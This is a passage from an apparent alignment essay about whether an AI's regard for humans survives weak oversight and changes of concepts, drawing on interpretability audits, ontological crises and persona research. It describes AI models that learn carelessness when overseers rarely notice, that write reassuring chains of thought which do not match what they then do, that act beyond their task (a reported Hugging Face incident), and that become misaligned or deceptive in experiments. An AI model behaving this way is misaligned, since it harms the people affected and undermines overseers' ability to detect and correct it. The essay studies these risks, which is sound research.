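A weak audit therefore changes people's views little, and those who disagreed before it will still mostly disagree. Repeating the audit doesn't help much if it always misses the same things. If disregard for human perspectives has only a 10% chance of showing up in the readable part of the model, even an endless series of clean audits would raise the first person's confidence to no more than about 53%.

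A weak audit can still be valuable when it finds something. Suppose the 9% audit raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If it raises an alarm, the probability of disregard of human perspectives rises from 50% to 90%. A tool like the Jacobian lens may be useful because it occasionally finds "fraud" or "manipulation", even if finding nothing is only weak evidence that they are absent.

The 10% chance in this example shouldn't be based on the J-space's share of Claude's activity. That share measures how much of the variation in the activity the J-space accounts for, which is a poor guide to how much of the model's decision-making passes through it. When Anthropic's researchers removed the J-space, Claude lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, so a scheme that needed such reasoning might have far more than a 10% chance of leaving a trace there. The chance could also be far lower,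 because Claude continued a Spanish passage without using the J-space, and a habit of ignoring people's interests might run just as automatically.

Disregard is also hard to find because there may be nothing in the model to detect. A telemarketer who calls at dinnertime bears nobody any ill will, so searching his thoughts for malice would turn up nothing. Auditors have mostly practised on planted goals, such as sabotaging code, that give a model something to conceal. A tool that catches 81% of those might catch far fewer cases where the model gives people's wishes no weight. It may be more useful to look for regard, by changing only the model's representation of what people want and checking whether its choices change.

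### How opacity could make an AI stop caring

So far we have assumed that the AI's values are fixed and that people are trying to discover them. But during training, what people can see helps determine what those values become.

Take an AI that learns by trial and error to draw up schedules for a clinic. A considerate schedule earns a reward of 8. A careless one, which leaves frail patients waiting for hours, runs more appointments and earns 10, but the overseers take off 6 if they notice the waiting. If they notice with probability *q*, the careless schedule earns on average

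10 − 6q.

Carelessness earns more than 8 whenever *q* is below one third. If the overseers notice it half the time, it earns 7 and training discourages it. If they notice it one time in ten, it earns 9.4 and training strengthens whatever in the network produced it. An AI that began with some concern for the patients could gradually lose it, at least in its scheduling.

The AI described earlier, which had no regard for people, dropped a plan only while the expected penalty was large enough. Its goals were already settled, so the chance of a penalty affected only its choices. During training, that chance affects which goals an AI ends up with. Giving overseers a better view only after training would reveal the resulting flaws in its goals but not correct them.

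Developers commonly have another AI judge whether a model's actions fit a written set of principles, and reward the model accordingly. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the overseers cover and how the model generalizes to the rest. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but they didn't follow the spirit of their other training and did much that was outside their task. One might expect gaps in the overseers' coverage to produce this pattern, though a single incident can't show that they were the cause.

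Opacity alone does not cause this. If nobody could see the patients waiting but careless schedules brought no extra reward, training would not favour those schedules, and whatever concern the AI had picked up from human writing might survive. A model that learns to be considerate in a thousand visible situations may also be considerate in hidden ones, because one general habit is simpler than a habit with exceptions. But the exceptions bring more reward, and the more an AI is trained on results alone, the more chances it has to learn them.

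Alien concepts therefore matter to the argument even if they never prevent an AI from understanding people. An AI that plans in terms its overseers can't follow will have side effects they can't trace, so *q* will be low for those effects. The overseers would keep rewarding good results, sincerely believing that no one was harmed in achieving them.

Better tools may become less reliable if developers reward the model during training for what the tools reveal. A model rewarded for a reassuring chain of thought may learn to write one regardless of what it then does. Tools that read activations could have the same problem, since training can also change what appears in the J-space. Developers who use one tool to shape a model would need a different one, kept out of training, to check whether the training had worked.

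## Whether regard for humans survives a change of concepts

An AI could lose its concern for people through weak oversight, but also by learning more about the world, even if nobody ever rewarded it for being careless. Its regard for humans has to be expressed in concepts from its ontology. If it later replaces those concepts, it needs a way to work out what its old concern applies to now. Wentworth mentioned this kind of change, an ontological crisis, as one way a translation of human concepts could work for years and then fail.

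### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an AI that models the world with classical physics. Its goal is to keep part of a room at a fixed temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The AI's predictions improve, but its goal now refers to things missing from its model, and it cannot plan until it settles what the goal means.

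A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings or a reward signal, which stay the same whatever theory of physics the AI holds. De Blanc rejects this option because people want the AI to change the world, and an AI that cared only about a signal might tamper with that signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let *U* give a value to every state in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state *s*, the probability that it corresponds to each old state *o*. The AI then values a new state by translating it back and taking the average:

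U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states.

He chooses the map by testing how well each model can stand in for the other. The AI translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. With a good map, this prediction matches the one the new model makes directly. The same has to hold in the opposite direction, and the two models also have to predict the same sensor readings.

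De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor. It matched the new second position with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

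The answer is less obvious if the agent's owner wanted it to stand in the third position because her coat hung there, two steps from the left end. De Blanc's map would value the new fourth position at 1 and the new third position at about 0.5, so the agent would walk past the coat. In the old corridor, the third position was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and a map chosen for its predictions contains no information about which one she cared about.

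The original goal was also easy to carry over because the agent's sensors could detect the right-hand end under either theory, whereas no sensor can detect a good life. De Blanc offers the method as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

Many changes of concepts cause no problem. Russian, as Pierucci and colleagues note, has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. If a decorator promises to paint a door blue and then learns Russian, the promise is as clear as before, because both of the new colours fall within the old one. An AI's regard for people would be similarly safe if its new concepts only subdivided the old ones. Problems arise when a new concept combines part of an old one with part of something else.

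### What human values refer to

De Blanc considers an agent translating its own goal. A similar problem arises when an AI tries to serve someone whose picture of the world differs from its own, as Wentworth (2020) describes in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value things that they infer from what they see and hear, such as other people's happiness. These things are latent variables in their own model of the world, but people want others to actually be happy, whatever they themselves believe about it.

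Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave your name on a spacecraft that is about to leave the solar system. If the engraver leaves your name off, you may never find out, but you still won't have got what you wanted. An AI that aims at people's beliefs about an outcome can therefore go badly wrong. Suppose it asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures of each one. They give low ranks to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, and the AI concludes that they want any mass killings kept out of the news.

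Aiming at the real thing can be just as hard, because a concept may not match anything real. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. Wentworth argues that an AI using her model of the world will share her mistakes, while the things she cares about may not be defined in the AI's own, better model. He expects many concepts to carry over to the AI's model, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees. But he knows of no general way to tell which concepts correspond to something in the world, or what they correspond to.

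A reviewer of the essay suggests keeping the person's original model as a fixed reference. The AI would have to interpret every new theory it considers in terms of that model, so it would always know what the theory implied for the things she values. The original model would have to be loose enough to fit whatever the world turned out to be like. That seems possible for "my children are healthy", which makes sense under almost any theory of physics, but harder for a value that depends on a mistake.

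### Cheap substitutes

An AI could keep its goal through a change of concepts and still do something terrible. Suppose its goal is for there to be as many flourishing humans as possible. In its old ontology, everything it could make either was a flourishing human or was not. Its new ontology includes states that only partly match the old concept, and the AI has 100 units of resources for making them.

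| New state | Match with "a flourishing human" | Cost of each | Number it can make | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 30 |

The AI makes 50 of B. Its desire for flourishing humans is as strong as before, and it rates A as the better match, but B scores 0.30 per unit of resources and A only 0.09. The AI would choose A only if the match for B were below 0.18.

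A stricter standard would not help much. If the AI counts only states that match at least 0.8, it can still look for the one that takes the fewest resources. If it finds one that scores 0.81 and takes 3 units of resources, it can make 33 of them for a total score of about 27, which is still higher than A's. The more states the AI can search, the more likely it is to find one that takes few resources because it lacks something people care about.

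It also matters what the 0.6 stands for. If it is a degree of resemblance, the AI has nothing more to find out. But it could instead be the AI's estimate of the chance that B really is a flourishing human, in which case the AI has a reason to ask. Suppose people could settle the question about B at no cost. There is a 60% chance that they would say yes, and the AI would then make 50 flourishing humans. If they said no, it would fall back on A and expect 9. On average, asking first gives

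0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 9 = 33.6,

compared with 30 if it goes ahead without asking. So an AI that treats its translation as a guess about what people mean has a reason to consult them, and it loses that reason if it treats the translation as a definition. Asking works only if people can judge B, though, and Conitzer's ants could not have judged a plan to move the Earth.

The example also assumes that the AI wants to maximize something. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith hopes that AIs with alien motives could be safe, partly because they could use such concepts to rule out actions rather than as something to maximize. An AI that refused to replace anyone now alive would have no use for B, provided that its new ontology still recognized those people.

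### Revising concepts the way people would

Perhaps the AI could learn which concepts people have, revise them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the revised concepts to choose its goals, instead of relying on a mechanical translation. People often do something like this, as when they kept the concept of a tree after learning that wood is made of cells.

Values can be harder to revise than the concept of a tree. Imagine a community that justifies nearly all its duties as ways of pleasing its ancestors, then stops believing that the ancestors still exist. Some members might give up those duties. Others might keep them for different reasons, or decide that pleasing the ancestors had always meant honouring their memory. Others might keep most of the duties but drop the ones that only made sense under the old belief, such as leaving food at graves during a famine. The fact that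 the ancestors are gone doesn't determine which response is right. An AI serving the community would have to know how its members wanted to handle such a discovery, as well as what they valued before it.

This reply assumes that the AI can still represent people's original concepts after its own have changed. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to expect this for concepts that are natural latents, but nobody has shown that human values are natural latents. The reply also assumes that there is a fact about which revisions people would endorse, as does Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating people's wishes.

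The AI also has to remain motivated to do all this. An instruction to use the concepts that people would endorse relies on the concepts "people" and "endorse", which a change of ontology could also alter. An AI that came to count its own simulations of people as people might consult the simulations and ignore everyone else. Even so, protecting a few such concepts may be easier than preserving every human value separately. Developers could focus their tests on these concepts, for example by checking whether the AI still distinguishes someone's actual agreement from its prediction that she would agree.

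### Training values that generalize

De Blanc and Wentworth both write about idealized agents with explicit goals, but nobody writes a goal into a language model. Whether its regard for people survives a change of concepts therefore depends on how its training generalizes. Pachocki calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment. He separates *goal alignment*, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it is given, from *value alignment*, which is whether it holds to high-level principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment matters more as models become more capable, because they work with higher-level concepts and in settings less like their training.

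Pachocki describes two families of training methods. In the first, another AI judges a model's actions against written principles. The weakness of this approach is that the training doesn't cover every situation. Suppose an AI runs a care home, and its developers have trained it never to restrain residents. It later finds that a mix of lighting and ventilation keeps them too drowsy to leave their chairs. None of its training examples involved ventilation. A person who objected to strapping residents down would probably object to this too. The AI might not, if it had learned a narrower concept of restraint or had since adopted concepts that grouped this case with good air quality.

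The other family of methods relies on what a model has already learned from human writing. Developers might add texts that show AIs behaving well, or encourage the model to draw on the better-behaved parts of what it has read. An AI that learned its dislike of restraint from human writing would be more likely to extend that dislike to drowsiness, as people do. However, later training on very hard tasks can undo this effect by teaching the model motivated reasoning.

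There is some evidence that such texts make a difference. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments by Tice and colleagues, who trained models on artificial documents about AI. Documents about misaligned AI led to more misaligned behaviour, and documents about well-behaved AI seemed to reduce it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI works on methods from both families and everything in between, and that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he says nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, so developers have to find out by testing.

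### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why human writing might have such an influence. To predict text, a model has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, people who use Claude or ChatGPT are talking to something like a character in a story the model writes, and they can predict its behavior from its personality.

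The account explains why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that such training favours whatever character would behave that way, and someone who secretly puts flaws in people's software is probably malicious in other ways. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect, since writing it was now merely obedient.

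Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Lu and colleagues found that a direction distinguishing the Assistant from other characters existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from human text may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will find more of them and overestimate how human-like the model is.

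If the persona account is right, a model's regard for people is part of a character built largely from human concepts. This would help that regard extend to new cases as a person's would. But it would also tie the regard to the character's other traits, so training on data that never mentions people's welfare could weaken it, as training on insecure code did.

On a rival view, the network itself is an agent with alien goals, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. People often picture this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. If this is true, the agent that makes the decisions never had the regard for humans that the Assistant shows. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a fairly simple mechanism chooses among characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch to whichever character held their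 attention, even though none of the characters had that aim.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. It continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, as one would expect from a system that predicts text rather than an agent always pursuing its own goals. Another result is harder to explain that way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a task the model liked and one it strongly disliked. Although the model was only continuing the user's words, it made the coin land on the side assigned to the task it liked 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training gave the two sides roughly equal chances.

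The coin test suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text it is not supposed to be writing. But these are its familiar preferences, so the test is poor evidence of a hidden agent with strange ones. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the question. They did not find that the persona account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They think it could become less useful if post-training keeps growing, or if AIs learn tasks for which no human character is a guide, such as interpreting raw genetic data or running hundreds of factories directly.

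### A character who outgrows the story

Even if the persona account is true today, a model's persona may not protect people from a superintelligence. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) points out that no text contains a real example of a superintelligent AI, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate how its character would behave with concepts no character had ever had. The essay illustrates how little guidance the old character would give by asking what a very virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", where "plorking" and "greenge" are made-up words.

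According to the essay, present models may represent a good person's values quite faithfully, but those values could develop differently in a model than in people. If people became much more intelligent in ways they approved of, they would have to adapt their values to a new understanding of the world, through new experiences and reflection. A model would become more intelligent by solving huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems for reward. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect these two processes to produce the same values. It also argues that natural abstractions are unlikely to make the values match, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only where two minds make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would make better predictions than people do.

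One commenter replied that humans have no kind superintelligence to imitate either, so the comparison depends on how people would make themselves more intelligent. Choosing among embryos might be fairly safe, but direct changes to the brain could distort someone's values as much as training distorts a model's. Another commenter doubted that a model would ever have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, and thought its motives would more likely carry over from one stage of training to the next. The danger would then be a character who had resented people all along and became powerful enough to act on it.

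The second reply is persuasive about gradual change. A person who goes from school to a career in physics does not have to decide afresh whether to love her parents. But gradual changes can still add up to a large one, and her parents can object if she starts treating them differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* is more hopeful, and describes studying personas as an especially tractable way to influence how AIs behave in situations unlike their training. The essay's argument applies mainly to AIs whose concepts have gone well beyond ours. For those only somewhat more capable than people, a sound character could still help a great deal.

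### Reflections that the model never writes

In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues traced better behaviour to particular representations. They had found that a model's silent reasoning depends on the J-space, the patterns for words it is ready to use. This suggested that developers could change how a model reasons by changing what it would say if asked to reflect.

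The researchers started with ten thousand tasks and let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each one, stopping it at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong, and in others it had an opportunity to. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To create example answers, they showed Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked for a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task. They trained Haiku to produce these reflections without being shown the principles. The training never rewarded or corrected what Haiku did in the tasks.

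Gurnee and colleagues tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly inserted one. In the other, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks to increase fees. Another model scored the answers from 0 for full honesty to 1 for open deception. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for words related to ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, and ran the tests again.

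| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training | Before training, patterns suppressed | After training, patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, suppressing 176 word patterns removed nearly all of the improvement. In the second test, suppressing 63 of them removed only part of it. The untrained model also became more dishonest in the second test, so the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues think the rest of the improvement depended on words outside their list or on changes their lens could not detect.

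The tests measured honesty, not regard for people in general, and involved only one small model. Haiku's better conduct depended largely on patterns for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth", which developers can strengthen because they know what to look for. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, Haiku lost the good conduct that depended on them. A later model might lose it too if its concepts changed and it stopped using the patterns when it planned, even if it could still talk about honesty as well as ever.

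### Similarity and the learning of values

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn et al., 2023) tests whether an AI learns human values more easily if it sees the same similarities between things as people do. An AI can learn about only a limited number of actions from people's reactions, so it has to judge the rest by how similar they seem to the ones it has learned about.

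In the simplest case that they analyse, the AI knows people's ratings *y*₁ and *y*₂ of two actions and has to predict their rating of a new one. Let *c* be how similar the new action seems to each of the others, and *d* how similar those two seem to each other. With similarities scaled so that everything has a similarity of 1 to itself, the prediction is

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d).

Suppose a household robot has learned that its owner rates reading her letters at −10 and listening at her door at −10, and it is considering looking through her private photographs. If it judges similarity as she does, with *c* = 0.6 between the new act and each familiar one and *d* = 0.5 between the two familiar ones, it predicts a rating of 0.6 × (−20) / 1.5 = −8. If it groups acts by their physical form and sets *c* at only 0.15, it predicts −2 and may go ahead. An equally large mistake about *d* would do less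 harm, because setting *d* at 0.05 gives about −11.4, which is closer to −8. Wynn and colleagues show that, more generally, misjudging how new cases relate to familiar ones does more damage than misjudging how the familiar ones relate to each other.

They then ran an experiment with 50 short descriptions of actions that people might find right or wrong. Volunteers rated each action on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. A simple learning program received similarity judgments from one of a range of language models. It learned people's ratings by choosing among 25 of the actions and getting feedback. After 1,000 rounds, they stopped the learning and tested the program on the other 25.

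Programs that used more human-like similarities chose actions that people rated more highly, both during learning and on the new actions. They also made fewer harmful choices while learning. The exception was a scale for how difficult an action was, where human-like similarities made no significant difference on new actions, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult. In simulations, a program whose similarities were too far from the true ones did worse than one that ignored similarity. When the program's reward was the length of each description, similarities based on length worked better than human-like ones.

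The volunteers were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues don't claim that the volunteers' ratings represent everyone. The program learned what people approve of because it earned reward for doing so, which is very different from having regard for them. Its similarity judgments stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test what happens when an AI's concepts change after it has learned people's values.

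But the formula suggests that a change of concepts could weaken the robot's regard for its owner. Suppose the robot first sees the similarities as she does and learns to respect her privacy. It later adopts concepts that classify objects by their physical structure, and *c* falls from 0.6 to 0.15. It remembers both lessons perfectly, yet its estimate of how much she would mind about the photographs falls from −8 to −2. She would have to teach it separately about photographs, diaries, medical records and whatever else the new concepts had separated from letters.

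### An experiment on changing concepts

Findings from present models may not apply to AIs that no longer rely on human concepts. The results about personas and reflections come from models that learned most of their concepts from human writing, and researchers studied those models by looking for human words and character traits. The results show that human concepts can support good conduct. To find out what happens without those concepts, researchers would have to deliberately change a model's concepts and check whether it still had regard for people.

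Researchers could start with a model that manages the heating in a block of flats and train it, using ordinary language, to give weight to what the tenants want. They would check that it kept the flats warm even when the tenants had nowhere else to go. They would then train one group of copies for a long time on raw readings from thousands of sensors, rewarding predictions that are hard to make using everyday categories, and give another group the same amount of training on ordinary text. To confirm that the concepts had changed, they could count how many of the model's most influential patterns volunteers could not learn to predict.

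Training can also weaken regard for humans by rewarding careless behaviour, so the experiment would have to separate this effect from that of new concepts. Half of each group could get tasks in which ignoring the tenants brought extra reward, and the other half tasks in which doing so did not affect the reward.

| | Ignoring tenants brings no reward | Ignoring tenants brings extra reward |
|---|---|---|
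| Concepts stay much the same | Comparison group | Effect of the reward alone |
| Concepts change | Effect of new concepts alone | Combined effect |

If regard for humans faded only in the right-hand column, the main remedy would be better oversight of rewards. If it also faded in the bottom-left cell, where the model got no reward for neglecting anyone, de Blanc's problem would have appeared in a trained model.

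The most useful test cases would be those where the old and new concepts give different classifications. A tenant with severe hypothermia may stop shivering and lie still, and a model whose concepts were based on sensor readings might group her with tenants who were comfortably asleep. The researchers would have to make sure the model had enough information to distinguish the two, because otherwise they would be testing its medical knowledge.

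Researchers could then suppress the patterns for words such as "cold" and "suffering", as Gurnee and colleagues did with words about ethics. If the model stopped looking after the tenants, its regard for them would still depend on the old human concepts. If it continued, its regard would depend on something else, and researchers could search for the patterns responsible by suppressing others one at a time, even if nobody knew what those patterns represented.

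Any change of concepts that researchers can produce this way will be small compared with what a superintelligence might go through. They could repeat the experiment with larger models and longer training on sensor data, and plot how much regard for humans remained against how much the concepts had changed. A steady decline would be a warning to developers even if every model tested still kept the tenants warm.
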